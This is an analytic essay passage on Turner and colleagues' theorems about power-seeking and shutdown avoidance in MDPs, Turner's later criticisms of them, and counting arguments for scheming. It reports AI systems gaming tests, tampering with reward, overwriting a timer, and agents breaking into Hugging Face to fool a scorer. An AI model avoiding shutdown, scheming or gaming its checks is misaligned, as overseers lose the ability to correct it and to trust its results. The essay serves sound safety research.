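Proposition 6.9 holds for every discount factor, but it requires an exact copy, which small differences in timing can rule out. Suppose the robot can switch off on the spot but has to cross a corridor to reach the dock or the window. It can then be off one step sooner than it can reach the dock, and no swap of states removes that difference. The proposition no longer applies, even though the robot still has two places to go if it stays on and only one if it doesn't. If the robot could also stay in the corridor forever, there would be an exact copy again, because we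 could swap "off" and "corridor".

Turner and colleagues suggest that, by Proposition 6.9, optimal policies in a room with a vase tend not to break it immediately, since that would strictly reduce the agent's options. This partly explains why random goals worked for AUP. If breaking things reduces what an agent can do for most goals, a few random goals will often be enough to detect it. But the suggestion holds only where breaking the vase saves no time. For the cleaning robot it saved two moves, so the futures after the detour contained no copy of the quick route.

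The main result, Theorem 6.13, is about agents that maximize average reward per step over an unlimited time. Even a million-step delay doesn't change this average, so only the agent's long-run behaviour matters. The agent may end up staying in one state or repeating a cycle of states forever. We can describe each long-run outcome by the share of time the agent spends in each state, such as half in the visiting state and half in its neighbour.

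The theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller, and neither set may share states with any other outcome that is strictly best for some reward function. If both conditions hold, then for most reward distributions, a policy that maximizes average reward is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller. The robot in the corridor meets these conditions, since the extra step no longer matters. Environments with a regular layout often meet them too. In a building with three similar rooms, for example, the outcomes in each room are copies of those in the others.

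Theorem 6.13 is about where agents end up, not how they get there, so it doesn't show that optimal policies always head for the state with the most POWER. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of a teleporter that can take you anywhere on Earth except one location. Spending a step to upgrade it to reach that location too would slightly increase your power, but it would waste time unless you wanted to go there.

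The paper gives a small numerical example of such a detour, which Turner repeated in his thesis. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, the detour leads to a state with POWER of 3/4, and the direct route leads to one with POWER of 2/3. These are the average values of the highest of three random numbers and the highest of two. But the detour is optimal with probability only 1/3, because the option it adds must be the best of the three. Turner and colleagues included the example to show that the paper's title is not a tautology. Turner told Filan that the exceptions made a few alignment researchers suspicious of his model, so some had evidently thought the claim held without exceptions.

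When two actions lead to sets of long-run outcomes that don't overlap, and one set contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the set that contains the copy tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal for average reward. Turner and colleagues thought such non-overlapping sets were reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible.

Corollary 6.14 is the result about shutdown. If an agent can reach at least two states where it could stay forever, then for most reward distributions, policies that maximize average reward are at least as likely to end up elsewhere as in any given one of those states. If it can reach at least three, the reverse does not hold, so it is not true that for most reward distributions these policies are at least as likely to end up in the given state as elsewhere.

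The corollary implies only that a robot tends not to stay forever in a particular spot, such as the middle of a room. It can still idle there for a while and then move on. But a robot can't leave a terminal state, so it can avoid staying there forever only by never entering. These policies therefore tend to avoid shutdown when the model represents shutdown as a terminal state.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that keeps the game's rules but removes the score. At one junction, going left takes the player into a ghost and ends the game on a screen showing the final position of everything. The other directions leave thousands of other long-run outcomes reachable. Corollary 6.14 implies that policies that maximize average reward tend not to go left, although most of the reward functions counted don't resemble the game's usual score.

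The result depends partly on which endings the modeller treats as different, even when the agent's available moves stay the same. Filan asked on AXRP what would happen if every game of Pac-Man ended on the same "game over" screen. Turner answered that average-optimal policies would then not necessarily tend to stay alive, since early and late deaths would lead to the same screen. Filan said this made such far-sighted agents a bad model of how a smart agent would behave. Turner agreed and suggested using a discount factor slightly below 1 instead and checking whether a similar argument still worked.

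Turner gave Filan a more extreme case, in which the reward depends on the agent's entire record of actions and observations, not just its current state. In a deterministic environment with two actions and ten steps, there are 1,024 possible records, half beginning with "left" and half with "right". The split is even if going left switches the agent off, too, provided the record still lists the useless actions that follow. As many reward functions then favour left as right, so instrumental convergence disappears.

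Turner acknowledged to Filan that the symmetry arguments might also fail for the kind of reward function people usually write, which gives points for a few features, such as the number of clean rooms. Permuting the rewards of individual states may turn such a function into one that nobody could write in terms of those features. Turner expected that the arguments would often still work, because environments tend to have symmetries between features as well, but he hadn't studied the question.

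### Conjectures and caveats in the 2021 paper

The proofs cover finite MDPs in which the agent sees the whole state and follows an optimal policy. In their discussion section, Turner and colleagues go beyond this setting and imagine an intelligent real-world agent that maximizes average reward, whose designers plan to deactivate it if it misbehaves. They take their results to suggest that this plan might fail, because such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". This argument applies Corollary 6.14 and depends on the assumption that the real situation resembles the model.

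They next conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". None of the theorems covers this. An MDP has only one decision-maker, with everyone else modeled as part of the environment, and the definitions don't mention resources. Even the step from average reward to a γ slightly below 1 is only partly proved. The paper shows that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close to 1. The researchers leave the corresponding question, about which actions tend to be optimal, to future work. In the same discussion section, they admit that they didn't yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER disempower others.

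On AXRP, Turner described preliminary work on this question that he had supervised, by Jacob Stavrianos. It covered games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. If each player's power is measured against what the others are actually doing, the players' powers add up to at least that total, and equal it only in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. For example, two bad chess players can each have the power to win, because each could beat the moves the other is actually making. As both improve, their combined power falls.

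Filan objected that life is often not like this, because someone who invents the computer and sells it gives everybody more power, and AI might do the same. Turner had no formal result for such cases, but he expected that straightforward ways for an AI to gain power would mostly involve taking it from people, because people already compete for power and would have found any easy way to get it. His argument is plausible, but the theorems don't support it.

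Turner and colleagues also expected their main conclusions to generalize beyond optimal policies and finite MDPs, and thought that more complex environments probably create stronger incentives to seek power. To support generalizing beyond optimal policies, they pointed out that RL research aims to bring learned policies closer to optimality. This is a reason to study optimal policies, but it can't show that suboptimal policies have the same tendencies. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledged in the abstract of the sequel that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal".

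In the original paper, Turner and colleagues say that they make no claims about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible, and that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". They caution that many real-world tasks are only partially observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They add that irregular randomness in an environment can make the exact symmetries hard to find. Turner told Filan he suspected that a nearly exact symmetry would give a slightly weaker conclusion, but he had not proved it.

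A footnote to the definition of "most" adds another caveat. Counting the members of an orbit gives every permutation equal weight, but people may be more likely to specify some than others. Designers who want the robot to accept being switched off will aim for the first two rows of the table, even though those rows are outnumbered. According to the discussion section, designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but this may be hard. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the caveat from the designers' choice to training, since the goals an agent learns come from the training process rather than a random draw from all possible rewards.

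Anyone who read the whole paper carefully therefore had enough information to avoid applying the theorems directly to trained systems. Turner said on AXRP in September 2021 that the paper alone should not be "a significant update for real world AI risk".

But parts of the text encourage the wider reading. The introduction describes optimal policies as "a reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents, which makes a result about optimal policies sound like a result about any sufficiently capable AI. The conclusion states without qualification that "many real-world environments have symmetries which produce power-seeking incentives", although the paper proves this only for environments that meet its conditions.

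The abstract is probably the part most people read, and it contains none of the caveats about learned policies. Turner and colleagues begin it with a disagreement about whether intelligent RL agents would seek resources and power, then answer with theorems about optimal policies without pointing out the change of subject.

The warning that learned policies are rarely optimal suggests only that a trained agent pursues reward imperfectly. Turner later objected that it may not pursue reward at all. This objection does not affect the proofs. In a critical note he added in May 2023 to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal companion post to the paper, he still called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims".

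## What the authors later said was wrong with the theorems' framing

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, told Turner much of what was wrong with the framing while Turner was still developing the theorems. In an online discussion, Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong instrumental goals. Ngo thought this depended on how the agent was created. He thought a highly intelligent planner with no goals yet would probably develop such goals if trained on a random reward function, but a neural network that started from random settings would probably get stuck in some simple routine and never form the concept of a goal.

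Turner agreed that he had been discussing optimal policies and that the path training takes also matters. Ngo then said that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He wrote that the optimal policy for a human would probably include being born with an arbitrarily large amount of knowledge, which doesn't help anyone predict what people do.

Turner gave two reasons for studying optimal policies anyway. The first was that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, so it helps to know how that policy behaves. He admitted that the proofs cover algorithms that keep a table of every state, which nobody uses for serious work. His second reason was that optimal behaviour is easier to theorize about than nearly optimal behaviour, so it is a natural place to start. He compared Ngo to someone who rejects a physicist's model of a spherical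 cow because real cows aren't spheres. Ngo replied that Turner's cow had infinite weight, so the model implied that it would swallow the surrounding spacetime. He considered an optimal policy a "cheat sheet" rather than a skill, and thought the two look alike only in very simple cases.

Ngo also said that an agent's instrumental behaviour depends on the goals it has learned, and that these may differ greatly from a sample of reward functions. Turner granted that this mattered but remained "highly skeptical" that his idealized theory made anyone reason worse. He later added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been "very right", that he himself had been "very wrong", and that not listening had been a serious error that made his work much less impactful.

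The earliest dated statement is Turner's *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), in which he regretted working on power-seeking for so long but listed both papers among his achievements. He wrote that instrumental convergence had been a mystery to him in 2019, "and now it's not".

Turner also lists his mistakes on his website. In an entry dated 25 July 2022, he wrote that he had spent thousands of hours proving theorems about the "tendencies" of "reinforcement learning" agents. He put both terms in quotation marks because he had come to distrust their connotations. He had realized only later that such agents need not try to optimize their reward.

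In his March 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner blamed those misdirected hours on a "meme" that RL produces reward maximizers. In a footnote he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", since he had written two papers on them. He meant the 2021 paper and its sequel, though elsewhere he has judged the sequel less harshly.

The remark about retraction comes from reflections, dated October 2024, on Alex Turner's research page. He wrote that the papers embody a "brash, loud confusion" typical of LessWrong around 2018, because they treat reward as the agent's goal. He wanted to stop the 2021 paper from potentially misleading people into thinking that optimal policies are "practically relevant for forecasting power-seeking behavior from RL training".

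These remarks mix separate complaints about optimal policies, about reward and about counting. The complaints are not equally strong, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

### Optimal policies and trained ones

Anyone who applies theorems about optimal policies to a trained system needs a reason to think training gets close to the optimum in the relevant respects.

The convergence proofs that Turner once cited to Ngo don't supply that reason. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, uses an algorithm called value iteration to explain why. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly passes value from each state back to the states that lead to it. If a hugely rewarding drug is on the other side of the world, the states just before taking it gain value first, then the states before those, and so on back to the agent's current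 state. The resulting policy is to cross the world and take the drug.

People who have never tried the drug don't do this. The proofs for learning agents assume, roughly, that the agent keeps trying every action, and Turner notes that a real AI that tried every action even once would quickly destroy itself. So the proofs' guarantee doesn't extend to systems that learn in anything like the real world.

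This defeats only the inference from "optimal policies do X" to "training will produce a policy that does X". It leaves open whether we can still learn from simplified models, and Turner had given Ngo a good argument that we can. Turner didn't know how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he could confidently predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him checkmate him in two moves. Likewise, if we can see that being switched off would frustrate most goals, a very capable agent with one of those goals can see it too, even if its policy is far from optimal.

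That argument works for an agent that already has a goal and plans how to achieve it. The theorems give the conditions under which "most goals" is literally true for such an agent, but they can't show whether training will produce one.

A commenter on the 2024 essay defended idealized models differently, arguing that researchers design RL algorithms to achieve high reward, so if a system would be dangerous even with perfect learning, imperfect learning is unlikely to make it safe. The commenter compared expecting otherwise to hoping a rocket will reach the moon because of the errors in our equations and not despite them. Turner had similarly told Ngo that anyone who expects a design to be unsafe at the optimum but safe in practice "should have a strong story for why".

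This is a fair demand to make of a company that wants to deploy such a system, but it's less useful for prediction. Trained policies don't simply deviate from the optimal policy by small errors, as a rocket deviates from its course. Ngo said he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but he was still sure that AlphaStar, a system trained to play it, would not take over the world.

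### Reward as an update

Turner's complaint about reward would apply even if training worked very well. It concerns what the numbers do in the algorithms he has in mind, known as policy-gradient methods, which include PPO. The system acts, and the algorithm works out which small change to the network's parameters would make each of those actions more likely in similar situations. It then makes that change, scaled by the reward:

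change in parameters = step size × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

In PPO the middle term is really the "advantage", which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. A large positive advantage makes the network much more likely to repeat the action, and a negative one makes it less likely to. This is why Turner calls reward "a per-datapoint learning rate multiplier". The procedure doesn't require the network to represent the reward, let alone pursue it as a goal.

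Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing things like the rubbish in its field of view and how to pick it up, so the updates strengthen routines for finding and moving rubbish. If the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, Turner thinks it would not seize the button, because nothing has strengthened a tendency to seek it. He adds that an intelligent robot that cares about putting rubbish away would foresee that pressing the button repeatedly would make it care about button-pressing instead, and the rubbish would stay on the floor.

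Turner argues that training can select for systems that get high reward without producing systems that want it. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, even though most of us don't set out to maximize the number of our descendants. Training also selects for whatever reliably accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally strongly for reaching red objects.

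The 2021 paper shows that avoiding shutdown is optimal under most permuted reward functions. It doesn't follow that a robot trained on one of those functions will avoid shutdown, even if the robot has become extremely competent, because its competence may serve some other goal or no single goal. Turner's later criticism of the paper is correct on this point.

But the objection doesn't remove the concern about power-seeking, and Turner's argument for the objection even uses instrumental convergence. The robot leaves the button alone because most goals give it a reason to protect those goals from change. In a footnote to the essay, his collaborator Quintin Pope remarks that the AI would probably want control over the button anyway, to prevent updates it wouldn't endorse, which would be "convergent power-seeking, not reward seeking".

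In his note to Ngo, Turner said he thought the theorems did have interesting implications, but for "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology". That is, a trained system might have learned to score possible futures in terms of its own concepts and to plan for the ones that score highly. The theorems could then apply with the learned scoring rule in place of the reward function.

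That would make the theorems apply to some systems, but only under new assumptions that can't be established from the reward function alone. The system has to plan in this way, its internal model of the world has to contain the right symmetries, and its learned scoring rule has to be more like a typical member of its orbit than a carefully chosen exception.

Turner doubts that the first assumption usually holds. In 2022 he and Pope developed shard theory, according to which people and AI systems have many partial goals that different situations activate. For example, how someone behaves on seeing their mother again depends on how the last meeting felt, whether they are shy and how tired they are, rather than on maximizing one fixed function. In October 2024 Turner still considered the theory broadly correct, though he wished he had called it a "frame". Nobody had formalized it by then, so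 it is a reason to doubt internal utility functions rather than a rival theorem.

Turner's objection about reward also applies to AUP. When a reader of the 2022 retrospective asked why he now thought AUP pointless, he answered off the cuff that any scheme for improving the reward function depends on understanding how training on that function shapes the policy. This is the same inner-alignment worry as in his AXRP interview, and he didn't develop it further in that reply.

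It is still disputed how far the objection extends beyond policy-gradient methods. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to those methods, though he expected similar conclusions for others. Critics brought up AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Turner said he would agree that reward was its target if most of its strength came from searching directly on the reward signal, but that it mostly searches on the network's learned estimates. One critic answered that with enough search such a system finds the moves that really win, even if its network overvalues capturing pieces, so it does optimize the reward. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a LessWrong user credits the pseudonymous writer Gwern with the broader view that reward is the target for a wide range of RL algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments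 that would settle the question.

The critics have a point about games, where the program knows exactly what counts as winning and can check the rules while it searches. A robot in a house or an agent on the internet usually has no such exact rule, so the AlphaZero example doesn't automatically apply to them.

### Has training ever produced a reward-seeker?

Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, that RL typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. In the 2024 essay, Turner called this nonsense and wrote that "we have never ever used RL" to train a system that intentionally does so.

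Since then, AI companies and their users have seen many cases of what they call reward hacking. Typically, a language model asked to write a program instead writes code that produces the answers the automatic tests check for. In a later essay, Turner answered people who took this as proof that he had been wrong. He argued that the term "reward hacking" covers both specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, and reward optimization, in which a model tries to increase the reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that calculates it. He said that almost all the observed cases are specification gaming, and that his 2022 essay had only been about reward optimization.

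Turner also made this distinction about OpenAI's work on misbehaving reasoning models. OpenAI had explained reward hacking by comparing the models to people who want money. Turner objected that those people want money from the start, whereas a model doesn't start out wanting reward and is simply updated by it. He said the results "kinda" showed a model optimizing for reward, but that it was optimizing for something like passing the tests.

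Turner's best experimental evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a study in which the AI company Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually to modify its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. That supports his view that models don't readily develop a preference for tampering, although such a low rate can also mean that a model seldom considers it. Turner acknowledges that the study tests only tampering. A system could choose actions because they maximize reward without changing the reward function, and he knows of no experimental data on that.

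He also doubts that anyone can yet test for it reliably, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. If a model writes in its reasoning that it should do something "to get higher reward", that would contradict him only if the model values reward for its own sake. It could instead be using "reward" as loose shorthand for doing well, copying the way texts describe AI systems, or treating reward as a means to something else.

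The boundary between the two kinds of reward hacking, tampering with the reward function and gaming the specification, isn't always clear either. A reader of the later essay brought up a model that was told to make a function run as fast as possible and overwrote the timer so that the measured time was zero. This is tampering if the timer is considered part of the reward function, but specification gaming if the timer is considered an input to it.

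In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates the risks of AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing the answers was a lesser aim. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed.

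It isn't clear that this refutes Turner, who defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. The agents did pursue a pass they hadn't earned, but those with impossible tasks never faced the choice in his definition, because they had no honest solution available. Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others cheat, which is odd for a system that cares only about its own score. A test score also differs from the signal that updates a network in training.

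The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous volume of records, and they warn that those agents made mistakes. Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to have serious incidents of this kind examined to find the underlying "motives" and how training and deployment produced them. Until someone does that for this incident, it can't be used to settle what goals the agents learned from RL.

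In 2022 Turner argued that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen, just as children come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. He has since withdrawn that argument. A language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before RL begins, so the thoughts are already there. He had noted in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed RL that starts from a pretrained language model, which is how most prominent systems are now trained.

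He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did then. Besides the point about pretraining, he thinks models may absorb the stereotype that smart AIs chase reward and then act on it, and that developers could easily choose to instruct or train a model to seek reward. But he still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce a reward optimizer by itself. He has written that, to prove him wrong, a published result would have to show that more than 70 percent of the time, in varied settings, a system chose a higher reward signal over finishing its task while trying to influence the signal itself. The system must not have learned to do this from instructions or demonstrations.

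Nobody has produced a clear counterexample to the 2024 claim, but that is partly because its definition is strict and the relevant motive is hard to observe. Predicting whether trained systems will seek power may not require knowing whether reward is their goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acquired credentials and access to servers as means to an end, whether that end was reward, a passing grade or helping other agents. This doesn't confirm the theorems, which are based on counting permuted reward functions and don't apply to a particular group of agents. It does show that instrumental behaviour can appear before anyone has established that reward is the goal.

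### Counting functions

The 2024 essay is mainly about "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly working towards its own. In a report on the subject, the researcher Joe Carlsmith gave a counting argument for expecting it. A non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will score well in order to reach that goal later. There are thus "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring non-schemers, so other things being equal, training should select a schemer.

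Turner relies on an analogy from *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay he had read in draft. A neural network learns to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, but the network is trained on the correct sums for only 992 pairs. A function that gets those 992 right can give any of the 19,999 answers for each of the other pairs, so the number of such functions is 19,999 multiplied by itself almost 100 million times, which has about 430 million digits.

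Nearly all of these functions are useless for addition. One picked at random would get about 1 in 19,999 of the unseen sums right. By a rough calculation, fewer than 1 in 10^184,000,000 would get more than half of them right; the essay describes this share only as too small to compute with standard tools. Judging by the count of functions, then, the network should memorize its 992 examples and fail at everything else. But in the 2022 experiment by Caballero and colleagues that Turner cites, networks trained this way did generalize to sums they hadn't seen.

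The count is misleading because training adjusts a network's parameters step by step rather than picking functions at random, and some functions correspond to far more parameter settings than others. Turner argues that predicting the result would require knowing what volume of parameter space leads to each kind of behaviour, which is much harder than counting functions.

His footnote extends this criticism to his own theorems, which count the members of an orbit. The mathematics itself is not a bad counting argument, because it includes no claim that training or a designer picks orbit members at random. It becomes one when someone concludes from it that a trained system will probably avoid shutdown, and the conjectures in the 2021 paper come close to that conclusion.

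The addition example also illustrates how little the count constrains the outcome. With a thousand possible final places for the robot, being switched off is best under only one in a thousand permutations. A process that favoured that permutation over each of the others by a factor of about a thousand would have an even chance of selecting it. The addition network arose despite odds that were longer by millions of orders of magnitude.

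So training can clearly be biased enough, but it also has to be biased toward the right behaviour. In the addition task, the training examples and the network's tendencies both favoured the correct rule, and researchers could check the result on any sum. It is much harder to check whether an AI will accept being switched off in circumstances its developers never tried. Turner's argument means that the count can't be used to predict what an AI will do, but other evidence is needed to judge whether it would accept shutdown.

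Defenders of counting arguments replied that Turner had attacked the wrong version. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, agreed that counting functions is invalid, but said he had always counted parameter settings or used the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to shorter computer programs. Turner answered that Hubinger didn't think anyone understands parameter space well enough to make the argument effectively. He found the Solomonoff version even weaker than counting functions, because the functions at least had something to do with neural networks.

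Another commenter asked where Turner's own low estimate came from. Turner had written that once we discard the counting argument, the probability of scheming "plummets substantially". But calling scheming unlikely also requires a view about what training favours, and Turner had just argued that nobody can derive such a view for future systems. He could fairly reply that a specific hypothesis with little support should start with a low probability, and his essay takes roughly this approach. People who think scheming would come naturally to a capable planner won't accept that starting point.

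### Systems trained to pursue goals

Turner's claim in the 2024 essay was narrower than its title suggests. He considered it implausible that just scaling up a language model and giving it light RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which updates a model using people's ratings of its answers) would produce a schemer. He explicitly excluded systems that developers deliberately train to pursue goals autonomously.

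Commenters thought the exclusion left out the systems people worry about most. One asked about an AI that reasons at length and undergoes very long RL training in rich environments, with rewards for outcomes, until it learns to pursue specific results in all sorts of circumstances. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", since people who train for agency might well get it, but it wasn't obvious to him that doom would follow by default.

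Another commenter accepted Turner's main point about light RLHF but put the risk at about 5 percent rather than something like 0.1 percent, and he didn't find 5 percent very reassuring. He also doubted that the models of early 2024 still fit that description, because their developers were probably already using a lot of RL on tasks such as coding. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, some of which pursued their cheating projects for days, look much more like the systems Turner set aside than like a chatbot with light RLHF.

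The old reply to Ngo regains some of its strength for such systems. If training on long tasks produces a system that plans towards results, no theorem is needed to make the everyday argument that staying on and gaining access would help it achieve most results. The theorems would make that argument more precise only if the system's learned goals also met their conditions, and nobody can yet check that in a large model.

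Turner accepts that power-seeking AI could be a problem. His worries include people turning models into agents and giving them large-scale projects, competitive pressure to automate decisions, and misuse by states. He supports tests for scheming, and rules that require decisive action if anyone observes an AI seeking power on its own. He objects to laws that treat such power-seeking as the probable outcome, and says he has become more optimistic since he stopped relying on the older arguments.

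### Krakovna's defence of the paper

When Turner published his retrospective in 2022, Krakovna asked why he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner, since understanding it better seemed "pretty useful" to her. He replied that the research was more useful than nothing, but that it didn't sound realistic that someone would write, years later, that alignment might not have been solved without his work on power-seeking tendencies. He conceded that one can belittle almost any research this way, but thought it was fair here.

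Krakovna didn't find the imagined sentence so implausible. She thought researchers might build on the formalism to design systems that lack incentives to seek power, or whose power-seeking stays within some safe set of options. She had also often referred DeepMind researchers, especially those who worked on RL, to the paper when she wanted to explain convergent instrumental goals. For that audience, a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference than the older, informal *Basic AI Drives*. She thought convincing such people that alignment is hard would help the field coordinate on not building AGI.

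Two years later Turner worried about much the same use, because people who train RL agents are especially likely to read a theorem about optimal policies as a prediction about those agents. Both of them can be right. The paper is a sound way to explain what instrumental convergence means and to show that it doesn't depend on human-like instincts. But anyone it persuades that the systems they are training will seek power is relying on a step the paper doesn't prove, and publication at NeurIPS may make that step harder to notice.

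This problem affects Krakovna's suggestion about design less. A researcher could use the formalism to look for environments or objectives without power-seeking incentives, state the conditions, and test whether trained agents behave as hoped. The experiments would still be necessary, because removing an incentive for optimal policies doesn't guarantee anything about the policies that training produces.

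Turner has remained fond of the mathematics. In October 2024 he counted 281 theorems in his thesis and described the papers as a "pure and sharpened blade" cutting through the informality of 2018. These criticisms are Turner's alone, except for the sequel's footnote, which Tadepalli also signed. Another co-author, Andrew Critch, influenced Turner's move to experiments on neural networks at the end of 2022. Turner says Critch helped persuade him that arguing on the internet isn't very productive.

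## Later theorems that drop optimality, and outside reviews of them

In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues wrote that they expected future work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Turner and Tadepalli attempted this in the sequel a year later. They had noticed that the counting proof works whenever rearranging the rewards also redirects the agent's choice, even if the agent doesn't pick the best option.

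### Choosers that don't maximize

Turner and Tadepalli consider any decision procedure whose outcome probabilities depend on an adjustable parameter, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes it favour A into one that makes it favour B. The pairing argument from the 2021 paper then shows that in every orbit, at least as many parameters favour B as favour A.

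The robot that ends the day switched off, at its dock or by the window can illustrate this. The three places are again worth 3, 2 and 1 points in some order, but now the robot can choose in four ways:

- A maximizer goes to the best place.
- A satisficer accepts anything good enough, and here picks at random among places worth at least 2 points.
- A noisy chooser prefers better places but sometimes picks a worse one. Here its probabilities are proportional to e raised to the number of points.
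- A minimizer goes to the worst place.

The table gives the chance that the robot stays on. Each row covers two of the six permutations.

| Points for being off | Maximizer | Satisficer | Noisy chooser | Minimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 50% | 33% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 76% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 0% |

The maximizer, the noisy chooser and the minimizer each favour staying on in four permutations and switching off in two. The satisficer favours staying on in two permutations and neither option in the other four. Ties count for neither side, so this is still a tendency to stay on, but a weak one. Turner and Tadepalli claim in the caption of a similar table for Pac-Man that two-thirds of the permutations strictly favour survival even for the satisficer, but their figures give two out of six. This error doesn't affect the theorem.

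They prove the result for seven procedures, including the four above. The other three are picking at random among the options tied for best, taking the best of a few randomly drawn options, and quantilizing. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of its options, such as the best tenth. Jessica Taylor had proposed it as a safer alternative to a maximizer. More generally, the result covers any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided that the larger set of outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one. It doesn't cover a robot that ignores its parameter and always switches off.

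In the sequel, Turner and Tadepalli also answer a question from the 2021 paper, whether more swaps guarantee a stronger tendency. If n permutations each turn any parameter that favours A into one that favours B, and no two ever produce the same parameter, then every orbit has at least n parameters favouring B for each one favouring A. They apply this to a toy environment in which an agent can shut down or enter one of two small rooms. The rooms contain three states where the agent could stay forever, which gives three swaps with the shutdown state. For an agent that maximizes average reward, avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit, whereas the 2021 theorem guaranteed only half.

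The sequel drops the assumption that agents pick the best outcome, but for these procedures it still assumes that they can bring about whatever they pick. The robot in the table, for example, always reaches the place it has picked. Turner and Tadepalli mention this distinction in a footnote, contrasting driving to a random destination with turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man player who presses buttons at random soon dies, but one who picks a random ending and knows how to reach it will usually have to survive for a while first.

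### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli reason about trained systems by applying the definition to the training process. The parameter is the reward function that the designers use in training, and the outcomes are what the trained policy does. The definition requires only that permuting the reward function redirects the behaviour that training produces, so the policy doesn't have to pursue reward.

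Turner and Tadepalli prove this property for one small learning problem. An algorithm has 100 tries at five levers, each with a fixed reward, and must then settle on the lever it estimates to be best. On each try it explores with probability ε and otherwise pulls the lever that looks best so far. It misses the best lever with probability at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, which is about 8 percent if ε is 0.1, so the learned policy is very likely to be optimal. The result is about learning, but it depends on the learning reaching the optimum, which Turner later said one can't assume in realistic settings.

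Their longer example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. They ask whether agents tend to leave the first room. They first assume that the designers can assign any number of points to any screen the agent might see at step 1,000. Leaving the room makes far more screens possible, because there are more rooms to see and more combinations of items and scores. A perfect maximizer therefore leaves under the vast majority of permutations of the point assignments.

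Designers rarely write reward functions like that, so Turner and Tadepalli next suppose that the agent earns a fixed number of points for each item it holds at the end. In the first room it can get only a key, but the training algorithm can also explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. They reason that if the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so if the designers swap the two values, training will produce an agent that leaves to fetch the sword.

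This argument assumes that every item has a positive value, that no two values are equal, and that training always starts from the same initial network. Most importantly, it assumes that an algorithm that can find the sword will reliably train an agent to fetch it whenever the sword is worth more than the key. Turner and Tadepalli do not prove this last assumption, which comes close to assuming that training finds the highest-scoring behaviour available.

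They trained no agents on the game, but they infer from another group's published scores that DQN (deep Q-network, an early deep RL algorithm) never reaches the key, so changing the items' values can't change what it learns. They think Go-Explore, a later algorithm, is much more retargetable because it is probably good at exploring. They suggest that impressive algorithms are often impressive because designers can direct them to many different outcomes, and that sufficiently advanced RL will therefore tend to train agents that seek power.

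Better training methods are plausibly more retargetable, since a method that can teach only one behaviour isn't very useful. But whether retargetability leads to survival depends on which rewards we permute, as an example in the same paper shows. Suppose the agent dies unless its first move is down. Most permutations of the rewards for the five possible first moves favour a fatal move, whereas most permutations of the rewards for final outcomes favour staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over outcomes more useful in practice, which is reasonable, but the theorem can't establish which kind a real training process has.

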